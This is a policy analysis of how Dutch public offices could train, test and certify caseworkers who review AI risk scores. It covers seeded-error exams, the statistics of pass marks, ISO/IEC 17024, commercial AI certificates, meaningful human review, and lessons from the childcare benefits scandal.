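The Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants* (2022) is mainly for senior officials and middle managers who run digital projects. It came from a working group on civil servants' skills led by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, together with the technology company Nokia. The report covers planning, data and management, and adds five attitudes: trust, creativity, adaptability, curiosity and experimentation. These attitudes suit someone who has to modernise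 a department, but a caseworker reviewing a file that an AI system has flagged would also need some doubt about whether the flag is right.

The European Commission's research service designed a broader framework, *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), for citizens in general. It divides digital competence into 21 competences at four levels and includes AI throughout. *We are all designers now*, an analysis of the framework, counts 523 learning outcomes. An employer can find good wording for a basic course among them, but still has to choose the few that matter for a given job. Cosgrove and Cachia intend the framework as a starting point for others to adapt.

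| Material | Most useful for | What a benefits office has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's programme template | Planning who learns what, and when | Learning goals, exercises and files |
| RADIO's online courses | General knowledge for all staff | Practice with the office's own systems |
| Broadband Commission's competences | Managers of digital projects | Exercises in reviewing individual cases |
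| DigComp 3.0 | Wording and levels for basic digital skills | A selection for each job, and knowledge of benefits |

General courses can teach people how to calculate an error rate or check a source, because the method is the same everywhere. But a caseworker's own office has to teach her which claims are outside her system's range, whether she may override a score on her own authority, and whom to call if she notices a pattern in its results.

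It also has to supply practice files with known answers, which are probably the most expensive part of the course. Experienced caseworkers have to agree on the right decision in each file, and someone has to remove or change the personal details. Municipalities that use the same system could share this work, as long as each adds some files that reflect its own residents and rules.

The remaining information could fit on one page per system, much like the leaflet the WRR wanted for AI products. The page would cover which claims the model was trained on, how often its flags are right, what it tends to miss, when it last changed and whom to call. If nobody in the office can fill in that page, the person responsible for the system needs training before the caseworkers do.

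## Designing the test and the certificate

After caseworkers have practised on files with known answers, the office still has to find out who can do the work. It can see who attended the course, ask staff questions about AI, or give them new files and check their decisions.

### Attendance, knowledge and performance

ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people, distinguishes having taken a course from being able to do a job. The final draft of its latest edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), defines a qualification as demonstrated education, training or work experience, and competence as the ability to "apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results".

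| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance record | She was there | Whether she learned anything | Almost nothing |
| Knowledge test | She knows the terms and rules | Whether she applies them to a file | About an hour |
| Performance test with seeded errors | How often she catches wrong advice and rejects sound advice | Whether she does the same when nobody is testing her | A day or more, plus the work of preparing the files |

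A knowledge test is still useful. Before anyone spends a day testing a caseworker on files, it can show that she cannot work out how many flags are right. It may be enough for a press officer whose mistakes are easy to correct. But a reviewer of advice about citizens should also have to decide real or realistic cases.

### Scoring a test with seeded errors

Suppose three candidates take a test with 60 files. The AI's advice is wrong in 20 of them and sound in the other 40.

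| Candidate | Wrong advice caught (of 20) | Sound advice rejected (of 40) | Correct decisions (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every score | 0 | 0 | 40 (67%) |
| Distrusts most scores | 18 | 16 | 42 (70%) |
| Reads the files | 16 | 4 | 52 (87%) |

Several Dutch AI exams have a pass mark of 65 percent. If this test used the same mark for the total, all three candidates would pass, including the one who never disagreed with the system. The total also depends on how many of the system's outputs are wrong. If 10 of the 60 were wrong instead of 20, that same candidate would get 83 percent.

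The examiner should therefore set two pass marks. For example, a candidate might have to catch at least 16 of the 20 errors and reject no more than 4 of the 40 sound recommendations, which only the third candidate does.

A candidate should also write a short reason for each rejection. If she sets aside an incorrect high score because she has a good feeling about the claimant, she has not caught the error. Two examiners should mark the reasons separately, without knowing who wrote them, and compare their results.

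The test should include several kinds of error, because people who have learned to spot one kind often miss another. If four of the 20 wrong scores are too low, a candidate could miss all four and still reach 16. Four files are too few to judge one person on, but if most of the 40 caseworkers miss them, the trainer knows what to add to the course.

Candidates should get as much time per file as they have at work. If they get ten minutes in the test and ninety seconds at their desks, the result is weak evidence of how they make daily decisions.

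### How many errors a test needs

A candidate who catches 16 of 20 errors has a score of 80 percent, but she may have been lucky or unlucky with the files. Her true rate is the share she would catch over a very long series of similar files. The Wilson interval, a standard formula in statistics, gives a range of true rates that are compatible with her result:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

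Here *r* is the share of errors she caught, *n* is the number of errors in the test, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent range. For 16 out of 20:

1. The middle of the range is (0.8 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.752.
2. The margin on either side is 1.96 × √(0.008 + 0.0024) / 1.192 = 0.168.
3. The range therefore runs from 0.584 to 0.919, or about 58 to 92 percent.

A caseworker at the bottom of that range misses two errors in five, while one at the top misses fewer than one in ten. For a caseworker who catches 80 out of 100 errors, the range is 78.9 percent plus or minus 7.8 percentage points, or about 71 to 87 percent. Putting five times as many errors in the test makes the range a little less than half as wide.

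The same uncertainty affects who passes. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20, and a candidate truly catches 80 percent of errors. Her chance of catching exactly 16 is 4,845 (the number of ways to choose 16 errors from 20) × 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or 21.8 percent. Her chance is 20.5 percent for 17 errors, 13.7 for 18, 5.8 for 19 and 1.2 for all 20. That gives her a 63 percent chance of passing, so about 37 percent of people exactly as good as the pass mark requires would fail.

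A longer test changes the chances of passing as follows:

| True share of errors caught | Pass mark 16 of 20 | Pass mark 80 of 100 | Pass mark 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 24% | 2% | 16% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A test with 100 errors lets far fewer weak candidates pass by luck. But it does not help someone whose true rate is exactly at the pass mark, who is still almost as likely to fail as to pass. If the office wants people who catch 80 percent of errors to pass, it has to set the mark lower. With a pass mark of 75, only 9 percent of them fail, but 16 percent of people who catch 70 percent pass. The office has to decide whether it is worse to fail a good candidate or pass a weak one, and claimants and caseworkers may disagree about that.

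Requiring two pass marks makes failure even more likely. Someone who truly rejects 10 percent of sound advice has a 63 percent chance of rejecting no more than 4 of 40 sound recommendations. If she also catches 80 percent of errors, and the two results are independent, her chance of meeting both marks is only 40 percent. An office that used its two targets as pass marks would therefore fail most of the people who only just meet them.

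At ten minutes per file, a test with 60 files takes ten hours, and one with 100 errors and 200 sound recommendations takes 50 hours. Testing in stages can save some of that time. The examiner could pass candidates on error detection if they catch at least 18 of the first 20 errors, fail those who catch 11 or fewer, and give everyone else a second set. A candidate whose true detection rate is 80 percent has about a 1 percent chance of failing at the first stage, and one whose true rate is 60 percent has less than a 1 percent chance of passing there. Most candidates near the pass mark would still need the second set.

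### Who sets the standard and who examines

ISO/IEC 17024 sets rules for bodies that certify people, whatever their job. It does not specify how many wrong scores a caseworker should catch. The introduction to its third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (March 2026), cautions that alternatives to certification can still be necessary for posts in public services and government. A ministry can use the standard to run a certification scheme well, but not to justify having one.

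The detailed rules are in a draft dated February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The certification body must start with a job analysis that identifies the tasks, the competence each task requires and how the exam will test it. Subject experts must take part, as must the groups with a significant interest in the scheme, and none of these groups may dominate.

For benefits caseworkers, those groups would include municipalities, unions and organisations that represent claimants. A municipality short of staff has a reason to want a low pass mark, while claimants have a reason to want a high one because they are harmed when caseworkers miss errors. The analyst who knows how the model fails should help choose the errors used in the exam, but the supplier should not decide which of its product's faults are included.

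The same organisation may both train and certify people, but ISO calls this a threat to impartiality that the organisation must control. The organisation must not suggest that its own course makes the exam easier, or require that course if an equivalent one exists elsewhere.

ISO/IEC 17024 now has a looser rule on individual trainers. Under the 2012 edition, nobody could examine a candidate they had trained, according to a presentation by IAF (2017), the international association of accreditation bodies. The new edition allows it if the certification body can show how it controls the conflict of interest. Anastasopoulos (2026), who works for an American company that accredits certification bodies, writes in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* that the separation between training and examining is "now evidence-based, not rule-based".

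For a government scheme the old rule is better, because it is simple and cheap to follow. Two neighbouring municipalities can examine each other's staff. The ISO draft in any case bars anyone who took part in a candidate's training or exam from deciding whether to grant the certificate. The candidate's manager should not decide either, since a refusal could leave the manager short of staff.

### What the certificate covers and when it expires

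A certificate for one system is more informative than a general one, but a general certificate is cheaper and staff can take it to another employer. *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI* (Bardak, 2026), a report for the EU's European Training Foundation, concludes that workers need guidance specific to their occupation as well as general AI literacy.

A scheme can combine a national exam with a shorter local one. The national exam could test skills that are much the same everywhere, such as reading an error rate and checking a source. The local exam could use files scored by the municipality's own system. A caseworker who moves to another municipality would keep the national part and take only the new municipality's local exam. Municipalities with the same system could share a local exam.

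The certificate should state its limits. The ISO draft requires it to give its scope, any conditions on its validity and an expiry date. For the local part, the scope could read "reviewing investigation advice from scoring model X, version 4". A manager could not then use the same certificate as proof that its holder can supervise an AI agent.

The certification body must consider changes in technology and the risk from incompetent people when it sets the interval between tests. For staff who use risk scores, both are reasons for a short interval. Interface's rule for people who oversee high-risk systems, a review every year or when the system changes, would be suitable.

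But if every small update cancelled 40 certificates, the office would soon stop updating or stop testing. It should decide in advance which changes cancel a certificate. Cosmetic changes, such as a new typeface, should be exempt. Certificates should lapse after retraining on new data, a new source of information or a different threshold, because any of these may change which scores are wrong.

After such a change, the office could first give each caseworker a mix of sound outputs and five wrong ones drawn from a larger set. The 200 results together would show whether the group does much worse with the new version. If so, everyone should practise and take the local exam again.

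Renewal also has to test whether certificate holders are still competent. ISO does not allow a scheme to rely only on their own declaration that they are. Points for attending conferences show that someone has kept up with the subject, but not that she would still notice a missing payslip.

### Retakes, appeals and staff who fail

Retakes give good candidates another chance after bad luck, but they also make weak candidates more likely to pass by luck. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20 and new files each time, someone who catches 80 percent on average has an 86 percent chance of passing within two attempts. For someone who catches 70 percent, the chance of passing rises from 24 percent with one attempt to 42 percent with two and 56 percent with three.

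An examiner can limit this effect by counting the errors from both attempts together, instead of using only the better result. Between attempts, the candidate should practise on the kinds of error she missed. The second attempt should use new files, because reusing the old ones would mainly test her memory, and colleagues might have discussed them.

Candidates who appeal will often dispute the answer key. A caseworker may argue, perhaps correctly, that a score the examiner marked wrong was defensible. If experienced caseworkers cannot agree on a file, the examiner should leave it out of the test. The ISO draft requires that people who took no part in the original decision decide or approve the outcome of an appeal, and that the candidate is not discriminated against for appealing. When an appeal shows that the answer key was wrong, the examiner should correct every candidate's result.

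One mistake is not enough evidence to withdraw a certificate. Even a caseworker who catches 90 percent of wrong scores will miss some, and the press may report one of them. A pattern of errors should lead to a new test, and the certification body could suspend the certificate if the risk to claimants is serious. It would withdraw the certificate if the caseworker fails the test and does not improve within a set period.

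If all 40 caseworkers truly catch 80 percent of errors and the pass mark is 16 out of 20, about 15 of them would fail the first time, and five or six would still not have passed after a second attempt. If the office required a licence, it would lose more than a third of its reviewers at once, mostly through chance.

A caseworker who fails could work on files without a score, or have a certified colleague check her decisions on scored files until she passes. Employers and unions should agree on this before the first exam, along with paid time to practise and what happens if someone never passes. Otherwise the office may find it easier to lower the pass mark than to reassign staff who fail. A single result from a short test should not be grounds for dismissal.

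### Certificates already on sale

The Dutch AI Coalition's exam is the closest product on the market to the licence the WRR proposed. In an article on training, the coalition, then called NL AIC, cited the WRR's report and presented its own standard, "AI for Business & Government", for professionals with higher vocational training or above. Van Haren, a publisher and certification company, runs the exam and now sells it as the AI Brevet.

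The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes, according to Van Haren's *The AI Brevet*. Candidates take it online without books and need 39 correct answers, or 65 percent, to pass. Each question has four options, so someone who knows 32 answers and guesses the other 28 would get 39 right on average.

About 85 percent of the exam tests recall and understanding, and 15 percent tests application. The WRR wanted almost the reverse, with some theory and mostly practice.

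| Subject of the AI Brevet exam | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Ethics, risks and trustworthiness | 20% |
| Predictions, algorithms and machine learning | 15% |
| Building and assessing an AI application | 15% |
| Managing data for AI | 15% |
| Applications and benefits | 10% |
| Data, robots and definitions of AI | 10% |
| People and machines working together | 10% |
| Future developments | 5% |

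Parts of the syllabus would help a benefits office, such as the difference between correlation and causation and the tables used to calculate how many flags are right. Other parts cover the Turing test, a 1956 conference and "logical levels" of human thinking. The syllabus dates from September 2021 and lists the EU AI Act only as further reading outside the exam.

Van Haren says the exam is for executives, managers and professionals who may become involved in AI or have to make decisions about it. It suits a purchasing manager who needs a general grounding better than it suits a caseworker, because candidates can pass without judging any case files.

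A voucher for one attempt costs €249.95 before tax, according to Van Haren. Candidates do not have to take a course, and the coalition does not accredit any, so people who taught themselves can take the exam. Van Haren also sells an online course for the AI Brevet at €1,300 before tax. Any certifier following ISO/IEC 17024 would have to control this combination of selling both the exam and the training for it.

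Other companies also sell preparation, including Capgemini Academy, whose *AI for Business and Government (NL)* course offers four half-day sessions for €2,130 without VAT. The company tells employers that the certificate guarantees the knowledge and skills "that are being tested". The exam mostly tests knowledge, so that guarantee is little evidence of skill in reviewing files. For 40 caseworkers, the vouchers would cost about €10,000 and the course another €85,000. An office with that budget could instead pay experienced caseworkers to prepare a test on its own files.

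Shorter exams have a similar format. The AI Basics exam in ManagementSite's *Opleiding* has 20 questions in 30 minutes, also with a 65 percent pass mark, and costs €279. Sample papers from the exam institute EXIN (2025) show 40 multiple-choice questions for its AI Foundation certificate, and candidates must get 26 (65 percent) right. EXIN's AI Essentials exam requires 13 out of 20, which is the same percentage.

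ICTRecht's *Opleiding tot Certified AI Lead Implementer (CAILI®)* describes a more practical and much more expensive certificate. It costs €3,475 excluding VAT, which covers three days of classes, teaching material and two attempts at the final test. Candidates write an AI guide for their own organisation and present it to a panel. They also take an open-book multiple-choice test, during which they may not use AI.

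Having candidates produce something for their own workplace is a good way to test people responsible for introducing a system, but it does not test whether they can review individual decisions. ICTRecht's panel consists of the main teacher, another ICTRecht teacher and, if the candidate wishes, a colleague from work. Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the main teacher could not have examined people from the same course. From the second year, holders keep the title by collecting points for activities such as courses, conferences and publications.

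In *AI literacy and certification in government* (2026), SAIG offers four levels matched to public-sector jobs and acknowledges that the law does not require its certificate. It places benefits caseworkers who use AI daily at the second-lowest level and enforcement officers who use a risk model one level higher. A caseworker who uses a risk score to decide which cases to investigate does both jobs, so her employer would have to choose her level by her tasks instead of her job title. SAIG says its certificates show tested competence, but its page for government does not give a price or describe the test.

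The sellers' descriptions contain no evidence that certificate holders make better decisions. Before buying, an office could ask for a sample question, the pass rate and any comparison of holders with other staff. If the certificate is for staff who review AI outputs, the office should also ask whether the exam requires candidates to find wrong ones.

### Whether to certify now

Interface advises governments not to introduce a certificate for AI literacy until researchers have developed a validated way to measure it. Without such a measure, a certificate could become a formality and encourage employers to buy untested courses. Training companies will also teach to the certificate's exam, and if a government later discovers that the exam measures the wrong thing, thousands of people will already have paid for the certificate.

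Interface's example from the United Kingdom shows how easily a course can become a credential. People who complete short courses on a government-backed website receive a digital badge meant to show employers their competence. The courses must meet a national benchmark, but that requirement doesn't check each person who takes them.

The research on measurement supports interface's caution. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 22 studies of 16 scales. Thirteen scales rely on self-ratings, and only three measure what people can do. People's answers to the questions within a scale were generally consistent with one another. But researchers had tested only a few scales to see whether they cover the right content, give stable results or detect real improvement.

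None of the studies had tested measurement error, which is how much a score varies when the person's ability has not changed. Examiners need that figure to choose a pass mark, because without it they cannot tell whether a candidate with 64 points is really worse than one with 66. Self-ratings have another problem in an exam, because candidates whose jobs depend on the result have a strong reason to rate themselves highly. *Meta AI literacy scale* raises similar doubts about the reliability and validity of self-ratings, and notes that employers need valid instruments when they select staff.

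However, this research concerns questionnaires about AI literacy in general. A test with seeded errors measures a narrower skill directly, and the examiner can estimate the effect of chance from the number of files. The test still needs validation, because good results in an exam room may not carry over to daily work. But the office can measure how many wrong scores its caseworkers miss without waiting for researchers to agree on what AI literacy is.

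Waiting also has risks. Officials already use risk scores, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require competent people to oversee high-risk systems. The WRR warned that if government takes too long to develop its own rules for a new technology, other parties will decide how society uses it, and that this may be almost impossible to reverse. Similarly, if public employers set no standard for certificates, many will buy whatever is on sale, and the 65 percent multiple-choice exam may become the norm.

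Prins and colleagues expected a licence to give staff confidence, which would help caseworkers who know the right answer but accept the machine's wrong one. A caseworker who has caught 18 of 20 wrong scores under exam conditions has good grounds to trust her own reading of a file. But passing a quiz on the history of AI could make her just as confident without those grounds, and she might then check less. The WRR's argument therefore supports a demanding practical test, not just any certificate.

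Interface agrees that employers should document an assessment of competence for everyone who oversees a high-risk system, but it objects to turning general AI literacy into a credential now. A public employer can follow that advice and still test whether its reviewers catch seeded errors, using the results at first to improve training. A compulsory national licence should wait until a pilot has shown that the test works.

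### What a pilot would have to show

In a pilot, several municipalities that use the same scoring system could test their caseworkers without consequences for their jobs. Managers should not see individual results, because they might give low scorers easier files and spoil the comparison.

The test should give consistent results. If the same caseworkers take two versions a few weeks apart, without training in between, those who do well on one should mostly do well on the other. Pass rates should also not depend on anything unrelated to the job. If staff with dyslexia fail more often because the exam allows less reading time than they have at work, the examiner has to change the conditions.

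The most important question is whether the test predicts how accurately caseworkers decide real cases. Over the next six months, experienced colleagues could decide a random sample of each caseworker's files again, without seeing her decision or her test result. If caseworkers who passed make no fewer mistakes than those who failed, a licence would remove people from their work without reducing mistakes. The sample must include files with low scores, or the pilot would miss claims that caseworkers wrongly cleared.

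The pilot could also compare trained caseworkers with those still waiting for the course, for which one office is probably too small. Suppose untrained caseworkers catch 60 percent of errors on average, their true rates typically differ from that average by about ten points, and each takes a test with 20 errors. The variance of their scores is then about 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.022. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to 70 percent, each group needs about

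(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.022 / 0.1² ≈ 35 caseworkers.

That makes 70 in total, compared with 40 in the benefits office. The trained group should catch more errors without rejecting noticeably more sound advice, and still do so six months later.

The researchers could check the WRR's point about confidence by asking caseworkers how sure they are of each decision, before and after they learn that they have passed. A useful certificate would raise their confidence in correct decisions more than in wrong ones, while one that raised both equally would be giving them false confidence.

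Before the pilot starts, the municipalities should write down what results would justify a licence and how many staff they could do without on scored files. If the test helps trainers find weaknesses but does not predict who makes mistakes at work, the municipalities should keep it in the course but not issue a certificate.

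## Giving certified staff the means to object, and checking that the scheme works

A caseworker who catches 18 of 20 wrong scores in an exam may catch far fewer at her desk. She may have less time there, be unable to see the payslips, or need her manager's permission to disagree with the system. Her employer controls these conditions, so a municipality that certifies its reviewers also has to give them the time, records and authority to use their skill, and then check whether their decisions improve.

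### Time, evidence and authority

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on human intervention in July 2025. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) stresses that human review should be more than symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision. The final version calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override the system, training and continuous monitoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The guidance creates no new legal duties, but an office that ignores it takes a risk, because the same authority enforces the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

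The authority had explained its thinking in a consultation draft four months earlier, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). There it suggested going through several reviews with staff to see how long each one takes. It set no minimum time per file, because a decision with small consequences needs less time than one that can take away someone's income.

An office can use that measurement to decide how many files the system may flag. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the office has 30 hours a week for reviews, it can handle 90 flags a week. If the system produces 270, each gets less than seven minutes. The person responsible for the system then has to raise the threshold for flagging or find more reviewers, because training can't make up for the lack of time.

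Reviewers also need the documents behind the score, and often facts that the model never received. In the draft's examples, an amount looks like fraud because someone misplaced a comma, and an address field is empty because the person has a protected address. A caseworker can clear up either problem quickly if she can open the file, but not if she sees only a score of 82 in red. She should also be able to correct the data, or the same wrong score may come back next month.

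Some reviewers have formal authority but cannot use it. In one of the draft's examples, a manager receives an alert about a poorly performing employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change anything in the system. Outside experts can also lack the power to intervene. The EDPS points out that when England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied it.

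Certified staff may still not object to an AI's result if they fear punishment. Staff at Polish job centres rarely changed an algorithm's result, because their handbook said that the system recorded every change. Their training also discouraged oversight. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

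Managers can unintentionally discourage staff from overriding an AI system. Suppose a caseworker overrides 100 of its scores and is right about 70 of them. A manager who looks only at the overrides that went wrong will find 30 mistakes. If she had followed the scores, there would have been 70 mistakes, but everyone would have blamed the system for them.

The authority's draft proposes that reviewers should not be punished for a mistake when they go against the algorithm, but that poor decisions can still have consequences. These two rules are hard to combine unless managers judge how reviewers reached their decisions, by asking whether they read the file and gave a reason that a colleague can check. Managers should ask the same about decisions that follow the algorithm's score. CAIDP, a policy research organisation that responded to the consultation, wanted intervention to be "active, informed,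 empowered, and accountable". Reviewers can fairly be held accountable for their reviews only if they have the information and the power to do them properly.

### What reviewers knew in the childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that this official received no information about why the model had given a file a high score. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

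If the official had held the licence the WRR proposed, she would have known to ask what had raised the score, but she would not have received an answer. She might still have treated the score as weak evidence and read the file with an open mind, which could have spared some families an investigation. But she could not have seen the part nationality played.

Her skill would have helped even less if a family's papers contained a small mistake, because the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, which the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. A parent who had received €9,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the costs could have to repay all €9,000. An official who assessed the file perfectly would have reached the same result. Many other families got into trouble because investigators suspected their childminding agency, so better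 review of risk scores would not have protected them.

Expertise was not always enough to change the outcome, either. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had acted unlawfully in one large case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. A certificate would not have given her the power to stop anything, but a rule requiring a named director to answer such warnings in writing within two weeks might at least have made hers harder to ignore.

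Certification could have made more difference higher up. Someone responsible for the model and trained to compare its flags between groups could have discovered the effect of nationality without reading any family's file. That person would also have needed permission to switch the model off.

The underlying problem persists. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that automated risk selection is acceptable without special legislation if it meets several conditions, including meaningful human review before the selection has serious consequences. It then asked the tax authority about its selection tools, more than 100 of which were in use, and reported the answers in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

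According to the tax authority (the Belastingdienst), a person intervened after the selection in more than three-quarters of the tools, while in almost 15 percent no one ever did. Some of that 15 percent may not need a review, because not every selection has serious consequences. For the tools that did have a review, the tax authority still had to establish whether it was meaningful. Staff had based the selection criteria on general experience in 40 percent of the tools, and very few tools had been tested for bias. In its response, the tax authority listed the missing or unproven human review as one of three serious concerns.

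Other agencies differ in what they tell their reviewers. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, surveyed public service providers and interviewed staff at eleven of them. Only 42 percent answered the main questionnaire, so the findings are no more than indicative. One agency gave staff no explanation of what its system had done, and admitted that this fell short of the data protection authority's standard. Another hid the scores from its advisers and added randomly chosen clients to their lists so that the advisers would not prejudge anyone.

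Hiding the score can be as defensible as explaining it, because an adviser who does not know whom the system selected cannot defer to it. The officials in the childcare benefits scandal were in the worst position, because they knew that a file had scored high but not why. A benefits office could ask caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the score, then show them the score with its main reasons and let them reconsider. This takes longer, so the office might reserve it for decisions that can stop someone's payments.

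### Whether oversight protects citizens or the system

Ben Green, an American researcher, thinks that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, but that the policies still make flawed systems look safe to use. When such a system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

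Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Certification could worsen the problem Green describes, because an employer can use a caseworker's certificate to shift blame onto her for a bad model or an impossible workload.

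The Dutch data protection authority's draft refers to a warning by Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that reviewers may take the blame for a poorly designed system. It insists that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone. According to *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), respondents to the consultation feared that a reviewer's involvement could legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They suggested making a senior person responsible for the whole process, training managers as well as reviewers, and letting reviewers put their disagreement on record. Critics in the United States have called the human in the loop "procedural theater", according to the Social Science Research Council.

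One reply to Green is that reviewers do catch some errors, as the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County did when their tool was faulty. Without the screeners, families would have been left with the wrong scores. However carefully an agency chooses a system, someone also has to read what the model never received, such as a letter.

Another reply is that Green's proposal needs the same evidence as a good certification scheme. An agency that has to show its oversight works must measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch, and it can do this before the system goes live.

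These replies defend human review, but an employer could still use it to avoid responsibility for a faulty system. To reduce that risk, the results must be able to count against the system as well as the staff. For example, a municipality could decide in advance to stop using the score if its certified caseworkers, with 20 minutes per file, still miss more than half of the wrong scores. It should also publish the results so that the council and the claimants can see whether it keeps to that decision.

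### Fewer staff and the time to review

On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the Dutch state secretary responsible for the civil service, presented a plan to cut 25,000 central government posts by 2035. That is 16 percent of the total, according to *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (Darroch, 2026). *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that ministries, inspectorates and agencies will lose the most posts, while the police and defence are exempt. The plan does not cover municipalities, so it would affect the benefits office only indirectly.

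*Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the cabinet wants AI to take over administrative tasks and contact with citizens. Van der Burg warned that AI is no miracle cure, because earlier digital projects often led to more staff and extra tasks. Central government grew from about 139,000 staff in 2021 to more than 168,000 in 2025, although every cabinet in that period wanted to shrink it (Gemeente.nu, *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen*, 2026). The staff cuts may therefore be smaller than planned.

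The effect of staff cuts on reviewers depends on how much other work AI takes over. Suppose a national agency's caseworkers spend 60 of every 100 hours reviewing files and 40 on letters and data entry. The agency loses 16 percent of its staff, which leaves 84 hours for the same number of files. If letters and data entry still take 40 hours, only 44 remain for reviews, and the time per file falls from 20 minutes to less than 15. AI would have to do 40 percent of the letters and data entry to keep reviews at 20 minutes.

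That would save 16 percent of all working time. The survey of Japan's government AI platform put the saving at 1.83 hours a week, or about 5 percent of a 36-hour Dutch working week. AI is improving fast and could well save enough time long before 2035. The danger is that an agency cuts the posts first, or uses the saved time to process more files.

AI may also take over the simplest files. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 files need 10 minutes each and the other 400 need 35, for an average of 20. If AI handles the first group, every file that reaches a caseworker needs 35 minutes. A manager who keeps the old norm of 20 minutes would then allow over 40 percent less time than these files need.

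*Dutch cabinet wants AI to help slash civil service* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an advisory committee on the civil service expects AI to bring efficiency only if government also tackles the build-up of rules and checks. Human review is one of those checks, so it could become a target for cuts. But Van der Burg hopes to make the largest savings by simplifying policy and allowing fewer exceptions. Simpler benefit rules would make files quicker to review and wrong scores easier to spot.

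Agencies will have to work out the details in the coming months, because the government's multi-year plan is due by the spring of 2027. An agency could set a minimum review time for each type of decision, and cut posts only after measuring whether AI has freed enough hours. Otherwise it may certify people to do reviews they no longer have time to do.

### Course ratings and override rates

Participants' ratings are a poor measure of how well a course works, as Lai and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews showed. A caseworker who missed six wrong scores last month does not know she missed them, so she has no reason to think the course didn't work.

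The share of advice that staff reject is easier to measure. The data protection authority's draft recommends it as a starting point for further investigation, and it should be used only for that. Suppose two offices use the same system, which is wrong in 10 of every 100 files.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice caught (of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Right advice rejected (of 90) | 6 | 12 |
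| Override rate | 14% | 14% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 92 | 80 |

The two offices have the same override rate, but office A gets more decisions right than the system's 90, while office B gets fewer. Setting a target for the override rate would be harmful too, because if managers demand at least 10 percent, caseworkers can reach it by rejecting a few scores at random each week.

The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. If a team's rate falls from 14 percent to 2 percent in a month, someone should find out whether the model improved, the workload doubled, or a manager complained about overrides.

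The draft recommends tracking citizens' complaints and objections as another signal. But these come late, and people who don't understand a decision may never object to it. They also reveal almost nothing about faulty claims that a caseworker cleared.

### Planting errors in daily work

The office can use seeded errors in daily work as well as in exams. The authority's draft suggests this and calls it mystery shopping. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British data protection regulator's audit toolkit, also lists it as an option. Airports have long done something similar, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

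An office should never change the score of a real person whose case is still open. If the caseworker missed the error, a family could lose its income because of a test. The office can avoid this as follows:

1. An experienced colleague takes closed files with a known correct decision, changes the personal details and adds a score. Some of the scores are wrong and some are right.
2. Someone outside the team puts these files in the ordinary queue and keeps a secret list of them.
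3. The computer system blocks every letter, payment and investigation that would follow from a planted file. If the caseworker tries to contact the claimant, her message goes to the test team.
4. The test team records her decision and then removes the file, so that it does not end up in the office's statistics or in the data used to train the next model.

The test team should try out the third step on a few files before planting more. If a planted claimant's bank account number happens to belong to a real person, the test could cause the harm that the office wants to avoid.

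Planted files about imaginary claimants take caseworkers' time away from real ones. If each caseworker gets 20 files with wrong scores and 20 with right ones over six months, and each file takes 20 minutes, she spends about 13 hours on them, or half an hour a week. For someone who reviews 60 files a week, about 1 file in 40 would be planted. That is much closer to normal work than an exam in which a third of the scores are wrong.

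Staff should know that planted files exist, but not which ones they are. The data protection authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. A Dutch employer also needs its works council, which represents the staff, to consent to a system that monitors them. Both are reasons to report results only by group at first, and to agree in writing that managers cannot use the results in performance reviews.

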